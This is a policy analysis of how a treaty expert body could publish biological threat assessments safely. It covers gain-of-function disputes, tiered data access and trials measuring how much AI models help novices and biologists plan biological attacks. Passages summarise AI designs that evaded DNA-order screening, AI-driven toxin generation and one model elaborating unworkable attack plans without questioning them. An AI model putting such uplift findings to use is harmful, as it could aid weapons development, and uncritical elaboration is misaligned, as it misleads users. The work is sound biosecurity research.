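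The government had asked the board how to limit the risks of AI models and computational research in biology, including the information hazards of publishing such research. This work, which the board did not finish, is close to what the BWC's experts would do. NIH lists no report on the subject. The 2026 policy generally does not prohibit purely computational work and leaves the monitoring of AI in biology to a group of government agencies.

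### What a BWC committee could do differently

The American interventions in 2005 and 2011 came after scientists had finished the work and submitted a paper. By then the scientists wanted credit, the journal had a schedule, and any intervention made news. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that in 2011 the scientific community had no precedent for withholding publicly funded results at that stage because of possible misuse. The NSABB wrote that managing such risks should begin early in the research.

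The BWC's experts could start much earlier than the national boards did because they would be writing the report themselves. Before anyone drafts a section, they could agree on how much detail it needs and who should see it. They would also need no legal power over a journal, since they could leave a sentence out of their own report. In these cases, only the Dutch government clearly claimed a right to forbid publication, and it gave permission to publish.

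The committee would have less control over its members and sources. An outvoted member could still publish an article elsewhere, as Wein did while PNAS held the milk paper. The NSABB could give advice on a vote of 12 to 6, but under the BWC's consensus rule the same division might produce no agreed text.

The US health secretary appoints the NSABB's members, yet the board's advice affected countries that had far more H5N1 than the United States did. Those countries supply virus samples to the rest of the world, and some had already objected to sharing them without a fair return. International membership would help with this problem, which the NSABB could not solve. The WHO's meeting had a better claim to represent international views, but it was small, and the researchers whose papers were in dispute took part.

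Every State Party could have an expert in the BWC's Review Group, so fewer governments could complain that outsiders had made the decision for them. Leaving the decision to the smaller Reporting Committee would reduce the risk of a leak, but it would give the excluded governments more reason for distrust, which the NSABB's majority cited as one of its reasons for publishing.

### The misuse nobody sees

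None of the literature that GAO reviewed identified an outbreak or other incident that had definitely resulted from gain-of-function research, although one source and two of the eight experts GAO interviewed raised the possibility that COVID-19 had. The risks of misuse that GAO describes, including those from publication, are hypothetical. This is only slightly reassuring, because fourteen years without an attack is weak evidence that publishing the flu papers added no risk. If publication had added the 0.1 per cent annual chance of an attack used in the earlier worked example, the chance of fourteen years without one would still be 0.999^14, or about 98.6 per cent, compared with 100 per cent if it had added no risk.

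Restriction is just as hard to evaluate. If the NSABB had kept the details out of print and no attack had followed, nobody could have shown that the redaction had prevented one. The known cases are also unrepresentative because they became famous when an attempt at restriction became public, which may partly explain why restriction seems always to fail.

The boards were also judging other people's experiments. A laboratory paper has to include its methods so that other scientists can repeat the work, and its authors want credit for all of it. An assessment for governments can usually leave the methods out, but its writers have to judge which dangers deserve the most attention.

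In March 2012, the NSABB had to write a short public assessment explaining a divided vote. It described why six members thought one paper was more directly usable for harm than the other. The description was fair, but it also alerted malicious readers to the paper those members considered more dangerous.

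## How published assessments of new threats have treated dangerous detail

Several expert groups have already published assessments of emerging threats, as the BWC's committee would do. They had to decide for themselves how much detail to disclose.

### Ranking dangers in public

The closest match to a BWC report is *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), by the US National Academies, private institutions that advise the American government on science. The US Department of Defense had asked them which misuses of synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms for new purposes, deserved most concern. Thirteen experts from universities, industry and government wrote the report in a little over a year.

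The committee compared twelve possible misuses. For each, it considered how easy the technology was to use, how well the product would work as a weapon, what skills and resources an attacker would need, and what defenders could do about it. It then sorted the twelve into five levels of concern. The committee described its examples as "neither comprehensive nor enabling", meaning that they did not cover everything and would not equip anyone to carry out the misuses.

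The National Academies committee relied on published research, expert speakers, public comments and its own judgement. Because it used no classified information, the National Academies could publish the whole report and discuss it with scientists who had no security clearance. But without intelligence about who might want to attack, the committee could not estimate how likely an attack was, so it wrote of "concern" and avoided calling its findings a threat assessment. A BWC committee would have the same limitation unless governments shared intelligence with it. Defining "concern" to exclude likelihood would help delegates, who might otherwise read a ranking as a forecast.

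A summary drawn from public sources can still be dangerous, as Esvelt's argument about compilation shows. The most sensitive part of the 2018 report is probably a table that lists the main technical obstacles to each misuse and the kinds of advances that might remove them. A government can use it to watch for a few important papers without following the whole field, but a patient attacker could also use it as a list of problems to solve. The committee limited this danger by keeping most entries to a short phrase. It also marked the advances that commercial research would probably produce anyway.

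The ranking also showed which threats governments could safely ignore. The committee ranked lowest the idea of spreading a harmful trait through a human population by inheritance, which it thought impractical because it would take generations. Such guidance saves defenders money, but it could also keep an attacker from wasting time on a bad idea. In this case it would give an attacker little help, because almost anyone could see the problem without an expert committee.

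In August 2017 the committee released an interim report containing only its criteria and invited comments through an online survey. It applied the revised criteria in the final report the next June. This order was sensible because critics could dispute the method before the committee produced a ranking. It would have a further advantage in Geneva, because discussing criteria reveals much less sensitive information than discussing a particular organism.

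The National Academies then included the ranking in a news release, *If Misused, Synthetic Biology Could Expand the Possibility of Creating New Weapons* (2018). Far more people read a news release than a report of nearly 200 pages, and they see the experts' ranking without the qualifications. A committee that spends months wording its report should take the same care over the announcement.

### Coming back to the same question

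In October 2023 a presidential order on AI called for a study of how the technology would affect biosecurity. The Department of Defense again paid, and a committee of twelve wrote the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). *The Age of AI* covered AI tools trained on biological data but not general chatbots. It again used no classified information and, according to its introduction, reused the 2018 criteria. The second committee therefore started with a tested method, and readers could compare its reasoning with the first committee's.

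The 2025 committee sorted the possible harms into three broad classes, according to how much of an organism the AI would have to design. This showed governments the limits of the technology without explaining how to reach them. The committee judged that no available tool could design a new virus from scratch, but by August 2026 the Chair of the BWC Working Group was citing reports of AI-designed viruses. The best-known of these infect only bacteria, so the committee was not wrong about the danger to people, but its summary was out of date within two years.

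Assessors can deal with this by saying in advance what would change the assessment. A University of Virginia researcher's blog post, *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), highlights the committee's advice to do this, with governments taking a certain step if a certain capability appears, instead of imposing blanket restrictions because of hypothetical future risks. This approach has the same problem as the 2018 table of obstacles, since a list of the developments that would alarm experts also shows an attacker which advances would be useful. General wording reduces the problem, but if a trigger is too general, a ministry will not know when to act.

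### Leaving out the molecules and the names

A team can also publish a striking result and withhold what it produced. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins reported that software for finding medicines could be redirected to propose a great many toxic compounds within hours. They did not publish the list of molecules or make any of them.

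Leaving out the list was clearly right, since the list would have helped an attacker and few defenders needed it. But the idea was also a large part of the hazard, because a chemist who already had similar software might have needed only to hear that the experiment worked. The best argument for publishing is that the researchers had not thought about this kind of misuse until a Swiss government laboratory invited their company to speak at a conference. Other developers had probably not thought about it either, and nobody could have written to all of them privately. Ekins later spoke to the 2025 National Academies committee, and he is listed on the agenda of a workshop on sharing computational biology, published as the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025).

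RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading AI tools for biology in their Global Risk Index but withheld the tools' names. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 were rated red, for high concern, and 15 amber, for a closer look case by case. A minister can see from these totals that almost a quarter of the leading tools worry the assessors, which is enough to justify spending money on the problem, while an attacker can't see which tools to download.

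A university can't tell from the totals whether its own software is among the 13, and outsiders can't check the ratings. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues cite the missing names as a limitation of the index when they introduce their own project in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*. Withholding a list may lead other people to rebuild it, perhaps with less care over who sees the result.

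RAND is developing a continuously updated successor. The public will see summaries and charts, and "trusted government audiences" will see the detailed assessments. Developers will also get a calculator that estimates the risk of their own tool and suggests safeguards, so a university could learn its tool's rating without anyone publishing it. UNIDIR included the project in an event on practical tools held alongside the BWC talks in August 2026. Some delegations have already seen a two-level system for describing biological risks, though a treaty body may not be able to choose which governments to trust, as RAND can.

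The International AI Safety Report resembles the planned BWC body more closely in its membership. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report covers all the main risks of general-purpose AI, so biological weapons get only a few pages. It states that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would give novices meaningful help. It also states that 23 per cent of leading biological tools have high potential for misuse, which matches RAND's 13 out of 57.

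Reporting what a company did in response to a test is a useful way to show that the result was serious without publishing the questions. But readers must trust the company's judgement, and a cautious company may add safeguards after a result that would not have worried another. The writers had the final say over their text and made no policy recommendations.

### Warning the people who might build it

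Many of the molecules of life could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove. All known organisms build their proteins from one form and their DNA from the other. A mirror organism, which nobody has yet made, would use the opposite form for each. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Some of them had hoped to create mirror bacteria one day. The group released a technical report of about 300 pages with the article, according to *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat*, a later account by members of the group in Think Global Health.

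The authors explained at the front of the technical report why they had decided to publish. They accepted that a warning would draw attention to a destructive possibility, and that publicity is not always the best way to deal with a threat. But they thought well-meaning scientists were the people most likely to create the danger in this case. Several funders had already supported work in that direction. If nobody objected, researchers would probably reach the goal eventually, and along the way they might make the organism more dangerous for an innocent reason, such as wanting it to be easier to grow.

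Their second argument was that the warning should come early. Making mirror bacteria within a decade would take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, with many skilled people and a large budget. A terrorist group could not do that alone, so a warning would give it very little it could use for now. The authors also thought that scientists could keep mirror bacteria hard to make by not developing a few critical components, but only if they knew about the danger before those components existed.

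Approaching the laboratories and funders privately, as a critic could propose, might have stopped the projects already under way, but it would not have reached a student choosing a research topic in 2030 or a company the authors had never heard of. The case for publishing the 2001 mousepox paper was similar. Some people who follow biosecurity also welcomed a concrete case to discuss, since experts often allude to dangers they refuse to describe.

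This warning had to include some sensitive detail. To ask scientists not to make something, the authors had to identify it, and the more precisely they did so, the less they would discourage harmless research. But a reckless reader could also learn from a precise description which steps matter. The OPCW also had to choose how precise to be when it added nerve agents to a public list, but in that case the weapon already existed and people had used it.

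Scientists responded faster than governments. An online post announcing the work, *Technical report on mirror bacteria feasibility and risks*, describes a new fund to coordinate research on the risk, with money from Open Philanthropy, the Sloan Foundation and other donors. In June 2025 researchers and policy specialists discussed the subject at a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris. In February 2026 Tom Ireland was still asking what steps would prevent a catastrophe, in *Danger in the mirror* (2026). Five months later, Parker, Crawford and colleagues wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (2026) that governments had not yet set out a policy response or a plan for explaining the risk, and that few non-specialists knew of it.

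In the earlier worked example, publication did well partly because somebody started on a defence as soon as the danger was public. Here, a very prominent warning had produced no clear government policy after nineteen months. Governments may have felt less urgency because the danger was at least a decade away, and scientists' own restraint may matter more than legislation at this stage. But publishing a warning doesn't ensure that anyone with power will act on it. Parker and colleagues advise governments to tailor their messages to different audiences, be careful with analogies and prepare for misunderstandings. A BWC committee could do much of this work for the delegates who read its reports.

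### Telling defenders first

Companies that make DNA to order screen their orders to stop people from buying the genes for dangerous toxins. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could produce designs that the screening software missed, and that an update had made the software much better at catching them.

The team had found the weakness two years earlier and told only a few people. Bruce Wittmann, one of the authors, said in a Microsoft Research podcast that the main screening systems had a first fix within a week or two. The team then tested the problem more widely with DNA companies and other partners, and told the rest of the industry in about July 2024, when better fixes were ready. A shortened account followed in December 2024, and the full paper in October 2025.

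Computer security specialists routinely brief defenders before publishing, and Millett's doubts about copying them in biology were generally well founded. The approach worked in this case because the weakness was in software, and the few companies that could repair it quickly had every reason to cooperate. No such repair was available for mirror life, so delaying the public warning would mainly have given well-meaning laboratories more time to continue their work. Before a committee decides to brief defenders first, it needs to know who they are and whether they can complete any protective work during the delay.

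Fixing the software took much less time than deciding what to publish. Wittmann said the team had a paper within a month, then spent a year and a half to nearly two years working out how to release it. Some of the officials and specialists they consulted thought that nobody could build defences without the information. Others thought misuse could be so harmful that the team should never share it. The team withheld some details, and then the journal's peer reviewers asked for them.

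### The IBBIS access scheme

The solution was a form of tiered access. The paper is public, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, controls the sensitive data and software behind it. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the scheme. Researchers apply to IBBIS with their identity, institution and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access. Successful applicants sign a usage agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. Microsoft funded the scheme with an endowment meant to cover its costs permanently.

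The restricted material falls into three tiers, and the most sensitive one contains the working software. The team sorted it by asking what someone could do with each item and whether publishing it would change the risk, given what was already freely available. This is close to the test that Lewis and colleagues recommend, and it often supported publication. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said that a lot of information went back into the paper between the 2024 version and the final one. Vague warnings may be safer, but they give experts less reason to believe them. Alexanian had heard from scientists who found the paper more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biology because it contained data.

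IBBIS intends to approve most applicants who have a reason for needing the data and either belong to a recognisable institution or have a good explanation for why they don't. It gives rejected applicants its reasons and lets them reply. This improves considerably on the plan for the H5N1 papers, which had no such process. The scheme also provides for releasing material when the danger has passed, and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. According to Microsoft, *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for handling an information hazard.

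It is still a favourable case. One rich company owned the material and wanted to share it, so nobody disputed who could set the rules. The applicants are researchers, so a committee can refuse them without causing a diplomatic incident. The funding is also exceptional. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) told the workshop on computational biology that managed access would be expensive and that academics and small companies could not pay for it themselves. She was discussing access to AI tools, for which NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes levels of risk and ways to verify users. Guarding the data behind a report also costs money.

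### Who looks for the danger

These projects relied on different people to notice hazardous passages. Fifteen outsiders reviewed the 2018 National Academies report, and nine reviewed the Academies' report on AI. Their names are public but their comments are confidential, so a reviewer can object to a passage without drawing attention to it. But the stated review standards were quality, objectivity, evidence and whether the report answered the question. Several reviewers had a security background and would presumably have objected to a dangerous paragraph. The reviewers did not see the final draft before release, so they could not have caught a problem introduced by a late revision.

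The mirror life group and the 2022 paper on toxic molecules both had biosecurity specialists among their authors. A specialist who is a co-author can raise concerns while an experiment or a chapter is still being planned. But co-authors have a stake in publication, so an outside reviewer is freer to recommend cutting the most interesting material.

Outside reviewers may cut too much, however. James Diggans, who works for the DNA company Twist Bioscience and helped write the *Science* paper, told the workshop how the review of the first report on the screening weakness went (National Academies). The reviewers' opinions varied widely and mostly followed their personal tolerance for risk. Because the team kept removing information until everyone was satisfied, the most cautious people had the most influence. Nobody could settle the disagreements by experiment, since that would have meant making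 the proteins to see how dangerous they were.

This is the veto problem that Bostrom and colleagues describe, and a BWC committee working by consensus would be prone to it. Diggans wanted an agreed vocabulary for information hazards and clearer norms about which ones are serious. Another speaker, Nicholas Sofroniew of the AI company EvolutionaryScale, said that experts reviewing one of its models had agreed fairly easily. He thought this might be because the company had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks. A narrower question does make agreement easier, but it suits a public report less well than a model the company can replace next year, because people will still be able to read the report when today's remote risks have become immediate.

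The reviewers also come from a small group. Michael Imperiale chaired the 2018 committee and co-chaired the 2025 one, and two other members served on both. Drew Endy of Stanford University reviewed both reports, Diggans reviewed the first, and Lentzos, a co-author of the 2022 paper, reviewed the second. Eric Horvitz, who led the Microsoft project, spoke to the 2025 committee. Lynda Stuart, the committee's other co-chair, had helped organise the workshop for which he began that project. Few people have the right knowledge, and it is useful that they learn from one another. But they could easily share blind spots, and most of them work in the United States. A government that distrusts American biodefence might not be persuaded by a report that this group had checked, even if the report were safe.

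The BWC's experts could at least copy how the National Academies handled conflicts of interest. One member of the 2018 committee worked for a biotechnology company. The National Academies kept him because they concluded that they could not find anyone else with the same expertise and no conflict, and they published that reason.

### Did the warnings advertise the danger?

All these authors avoided giving instructions, but they still publicly identified threats to worry about. Someone who thinks attention hazards are the main problem could object that they removed only the less important part of the danger. This objection has some force, but it applies much more to some of the warnings than to others.

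It is weakest for the 2018 ranking, which the committee built partly from ideas that people regularly discussed at open meetings. Engineered pandemics are now a standard example in public debates about AI, and Alexanian said she was surprised by how much of the discussion they take up. Another general report adds little to that discussion. The first prominent warning about an unfamiliar danger, such as mirror life, adds far more. In that case, though, the authors could point to a barrier that would hold for years, and the Microsoft team could point to a fix already in place.

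A competent person could have repeated the 2022 paper's work soon after reading about it, and no later fix would have made the toxic chemicals harmless. The damage is limited because making a molecule is much harder than designing it on a computer, and using it as a weapon is harder still. This is a reasonable defence of the decision to publish, but it depends on the later steps staying difficult. That could not be guaranteed in 2022, and AI may be making those steps easier.

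For each passage, a committee could ask whether the idea is new to the public and what would stop a reader from acting on it. If the idea is new and nothing would stop a reader, leaving out the method will not be enough. Publishing the idea would then require a strong reason to think that the people who need the warning can't be reached privately.

### The assessments nobody sees

These documents show that experts can often describe a biological danger in public without explaining how to cause it. They don't reveal the success rate, because an assessment that its authors judged too dangerous to release would not be among them. Suppose experts draft twenty assessments, find safe wording for fifteen and withhold the other five. Anyone who studies the published reports will find a success rate of 100 per cent, when the true rate was 75 per cent. The five withheld reports might also be the ones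 that governments most needed.

Other assessments are missing because researchers lacked the time or resources to negotiate over publication. The Microsoft team was able to spend more than a year negotiating over a paper that took a month to write, but a doctoral student with the same result might have dropped it or posted all of it online.

Successful secrecy is just as hard to observe, because if a laboratory privately warned a government about a weakness and the government quietly fixed it, there may be no document to study. Outsiders know how well the confidential phase of the screening project went only because the team published afterwards.

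## Evidence on whether published information helps attackers

Attackers seldom explain where they got an idea, so claims about what they learn from publications are mostly guesses. Historical records provide a little evidence, and researchers have also run experiments in which volunteers try to plan or carry out biological work with and without AI. These experiments are relevant to written reports because many readers will have an AI model to help them use the information.

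### The al-Qaeda memo

In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, sent a message about biological weapons to Muhammad Atif, who ran the group's military committee. Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book on the subject. He wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed these very dangerous weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" with repeated warnings about how simple they were to make. A month later the two men started a weapons programme with a budget of a few thousand dollars.

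The journalist Alan Cullison found al-Zawahiri's message on computers he bought in Kabul, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. The seller claimed they were stolen from Atif's office. If the message is genuine, it is good evidence of an attention hazard, in which expressing concern about a danger draws ill-intentioned people to it. Al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to mislead him.

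The evidence that the warnings caused al-Qaeda's programme is weaker. By 1999 the group already had a committee for weapons of mass destruction. Its leader, Osama bin Laden, had called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998, and Harmouch (2026) writes that the leaders saw this as an obligation. George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, traced the group's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, an attack no government could have kept secret. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* raises the possibility that the leaders turned to biology because their nuclear effort had stalled.

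These accounts are compatible with the memo, because a group that already wanted to kill thousands of people may have learned from its enemies which weapon to try. The warning may have been a television appearance in November 1997, in which the US defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar and described what the same amount of anthrax could do to Washington. A photograph of Cohen with the bag reportedly turned up in Afghanistan.

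Lewis and colleagues write that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda's programme, but one memo is not enough to establish this. Their other example, if correct, shows that even a ban can draw attention to the weapons it prohibits. They argue that when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan inferred that those powers thought the weapons useful, and went on to develop and use them.

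Al-Zawahiri remembered warnings that the weapons were easy to make, but his own group then found them very hard to make. An exaggerated claim is not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, because it is false, but it can attract the same people as a true one. A BWC committee could probably make its warnings less attractive to them by being honest about the difficulties. It would have to describe these in general terms, because a detailed account would give attackers another list of problems to solve.

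The book led al-Zawahiri to journal articles and other books, and in his message he suggested that Atif find someone to obtain them. A bibliography that lets a delegate check a claim would also help a determined reader like him. But he didn't expect to learn everything from publications, and he wrote in the same message that looking for a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way.

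### The limits of written knowledge

Al-Qaeda's first specialist, a Pakistani microbiologist, failed to obtain the organism the group wanted and complained about money. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His replacement, who had only a bachelor's degree, worked in Kandahar until the American-led invasion of late 2001 forced the group to abandon its laboratory, so nobody can tell whether he would have succeeded with more time. A US commission concluded in 2005 that the programme was more advanced than intelligence agencies had first estimated.

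The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had ample money and good equipment, and Japanese law protected it from state interference because it was a registered religion. Its members could read the published scientific literature, and they spent about four years trying to produce and spread two biological agents, but failed with both. The only anthrax strain they obtained was a harmless one used to make vaccines. Yet the cult did make the nerve agent sarin and attacked people with it in 1994 and 1995, so general incompetence does not fully explain its failure with biological weapons.

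Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) examines day-to-day work in the large American and Soviet weapons programmes and in smaller efforts, including Iraq's and Aum Shinrikyo's. She found that the main barriers were acquiring tacit knowledge and organising the work. Specialists had to work together for years, and the secrecy that protected a programme also kept its staff from learning from one another. Kathleen Vogel made a similar argument about published science in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), drawing on what scientists told her about skills and judgement that their papers had left out.

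These findings are reassuring about a terrorist group that starts from nothing, but much less so about people who are already trained. The FBI attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) treats insiders as a distinct risk because they can bypass checks that stop outsiders. It also notes that even a modest improvement could matter a great deal to a state that already has specialists and advanced laboratories.

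The evidence comes from very few cases. Al-Qaeda and Aum are the best-documented groups that tried to build a mass-casualty biological weapon from scratch, and only al-Qaeda is known to have left a note about what drew it to the idea. Even if such groups succeeded half the time, two attempts would both fail a quarter of the time. Both efforts ended by 2001, before online video tutorials and AI models. A group that read a warning, looked into it and gave up would probably have left no record.

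### The first trials of AI help

Experiments on AI measure uplift, which is how much a given source of help improves someone's ability to do a task. Most compare people who have an AI model and the internet with similar people who have only the internet.

An early RAND trial, published in 2024, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack on paper, with or without AI. Experts scored how workable the plans were, and the scores did not differ significantly between teams with and without AI (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, 2026). Scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with another. A trial with so few teams could have detected only a very large effect, and some participants lost time because the models refused to answer.

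OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, using a research version of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards to avoid refusals. With the model, the biologists' average accuracy score rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models were much weaker than later ones. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. However, a model's test score doesn't show what a novice could do with its help.

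### Novices with newer models

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little biology experience a range of difficult problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices were right about 17 per cent of the time with AI, compared with about 5 per cent using only the internet. The researchers describe this as a fourfold gain in accuracy, but their figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose a little more than threefold, which is still a large effect.

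Novices with AI scored higher than experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had also answered. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. About 90 per cent of the novices gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

In the one task for which everyone received the key scientific paper, people with AI scored 53 per cent and people without it 58 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. This result may be the most relevant to a published report. A good document may replace much of what AI provides, at least for someone who only has to interpret it. But the models did not have the paper, they sometimes refused to help, and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions.

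Answering questions is also easier than working in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest laboratory trial so far, which the non-profit Active Site ran in summer 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters off. Participants had eight weeks to attempt, without instruction, five tasks that modelled steps in making a virus. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

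Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. This result is compatible with AI having cut the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6, so it does not show that AI was useless. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish, and a trial of this size would probably have detected such a gap. To detect a rise from 5 to 10 per cent with the usual reliability, they would have needed more than 400 people in each group.

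A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 2.62. The share of people who reached each intermediate step was also higher in the AI group than in the comparison group for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. AI seems to have helped people get started, which could matter for an attacker with more than eight weeks.

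The trial also offers mixed evidence on the argument about tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show techniques that text does not convey. But more than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive in the laboratory, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor. Some practical skills may be easier to learn alone than the historical studies suggest.

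*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey that asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, to forecast the trial's results. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasters predicted 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the internet group would finish. They therefore overestimated both the novices and the AI. A BWC committee judging whether a sentence would help an attacker has to make a similar guess, usually with no trial to correct it.

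### Plans on paper

Gupta and colleagues, a team from Amazon and a consultancy, collected attack plans from 527 non-experts, 139 of whom worked on a biological scenario. Experts scored the plans without knowing which participants had used AI. The trial separated writing a new plan from improving an existing one, which is useful here because someone who starts from a published report already has material to work with.

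In biology, the researchers found no material uplift from the model, which Amazon had not yet released. To count as material, a gain had to be statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. The experts rated the model's biology instruction as equivalent to an expert's or better in 19 per cent of cases, but good instruction did not reliably lead to a better plan.

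Trained biologists seem to benefit more. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a laboratory plan for producing a known virus. Graders checked each plan for 18 errors, any one of which would make it fail. Twelve people using a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 4.3 errors, and ten using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The new model's users also did significantly better than six people with only the internet, but none of them produced a complete plan. The averages are rough because the groups were so small. People using an even older model had averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, although they had an extra day over which to spread their hours.

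In a separate exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to develop plans for catastrophic attacks. Graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. When a user proposed an idea that could not work, the model sometimes elaborated on it without questioning the premise. Anthropic concluded that the model was useful for developing plans derived from the literature, but could not replace an expert because it was not good enough at telling workable approaches from unworkable ones.

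Anthropic reached a similar view of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Biology experts gave it a median rating of 2 out of 4 for uplift, indicating that it saved them meaningful time. Less specialised scientists on Anthropic's staff produced plans that were only marginally feasible. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its mistakes. As a precaution, Anthropic treats the model as able to significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a known weapon.

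Anthropic's CB risk determination for Claude Mythos 5.1 is a company's judgement about its own product. In MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers encouraged Anthropic to run larger human trials and conduct independent risk assessments. Other developers' trials can be smaller. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which 20 novices had five hours to plan the recreation of a dangerous virus. Half used the new model, Beam, and half used a rival, Kimi K3. Most scored zero. The developer compared the models only with each other, so the trial shows little about how much either would add to an internet search.

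| Trial | Participants | Age of models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 15 teams | Summer 2023 | No significant difference between plans (p = 0.64) |
| OpenAI | 50 biologists, 50 students | 2023 | Accuracy up 0.88 and 0.25 points out of 10, not significant |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Mostly the first half of 2025 | Odds of a correct answer up 4.16 times (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
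| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Mid-2025 | Completion rate 0.79 times that of the internet group (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Gupta and colleagues | 139 non-experts in biology | Unnamed, unreleased when tested | No material uplift in biology |
| Anthropic | 28 biologists in the three main groups | Early 2026 | 4.3 fatal errors with the new model, 6.6 with an earlier one |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 20 novices | 2026 | Median score of zero with both models, difference not significant |

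The table should not be read as a trend. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cautions against comparing such estimates directly, because a written test and a laboratory task measure different things. None of these trials put trained biologists in a laboratory with AI, which is an important gap because a small amount of help might matter most for them.

### A general warning in the hands of someone with AI

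In 1999 al-Zawahiri decided that he needed a specialist to develop biological weapons. An AI model can now do part of that specialist's job, so a committee that publishes threat assessments has to ask what a reader like him could do with such a model and a report that names a danger but leaves out the method.

No published experiment appears to have measured uplift from a policy report. The trials above varied people's access to AI, not whether they had read a general threat assessment.

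The closest test concerns mirror life. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, asked twelve people with graduate training in biology to predict what would happen if someone released a mirror bacterium. The test took place before the public warning of December 2024, and none of the participants knew that report was coming. Ten had an hour with the web and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, and two had only the web. The AI group averaged 28.5 points out of 100 and the other two people averaged 43.5, but a group of two is too small for the difference to mean much. The model's false claims that the bacteria could not grow often misled its users.

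Esvelt, who co-wrote the warning, then questioned the same model while trying not to reveal any information. The model's summary scored 80. The participants seem mostly to have accepted the model's first answers, but he asked for examples and reappraisals whether or not an answer was right. He thought his ability to avoid irrelevant tangents also helped. A smaller model scored only 5 under the same questioning.

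A bare conclusion might therefore help someone using AI by giving them a reason to keep questioning a model whose answers deny the danger. A vague report could then be less safe than it looks. But Esvelt also knew the science in detail and questioned the model in a different way, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of knowing about the threat. The model, which dates from late 2024, also did the grading. A newer model might reach the conclusion without being given a warning, or expand on a warning much further.

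Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview could elaborate plans from the literature also suggests that published information can help attackers. Gupta and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, since their model did not materially improve biological plans that people had already drafted. However, those people were non-experts, and a trained reader might have benefited more from the model.

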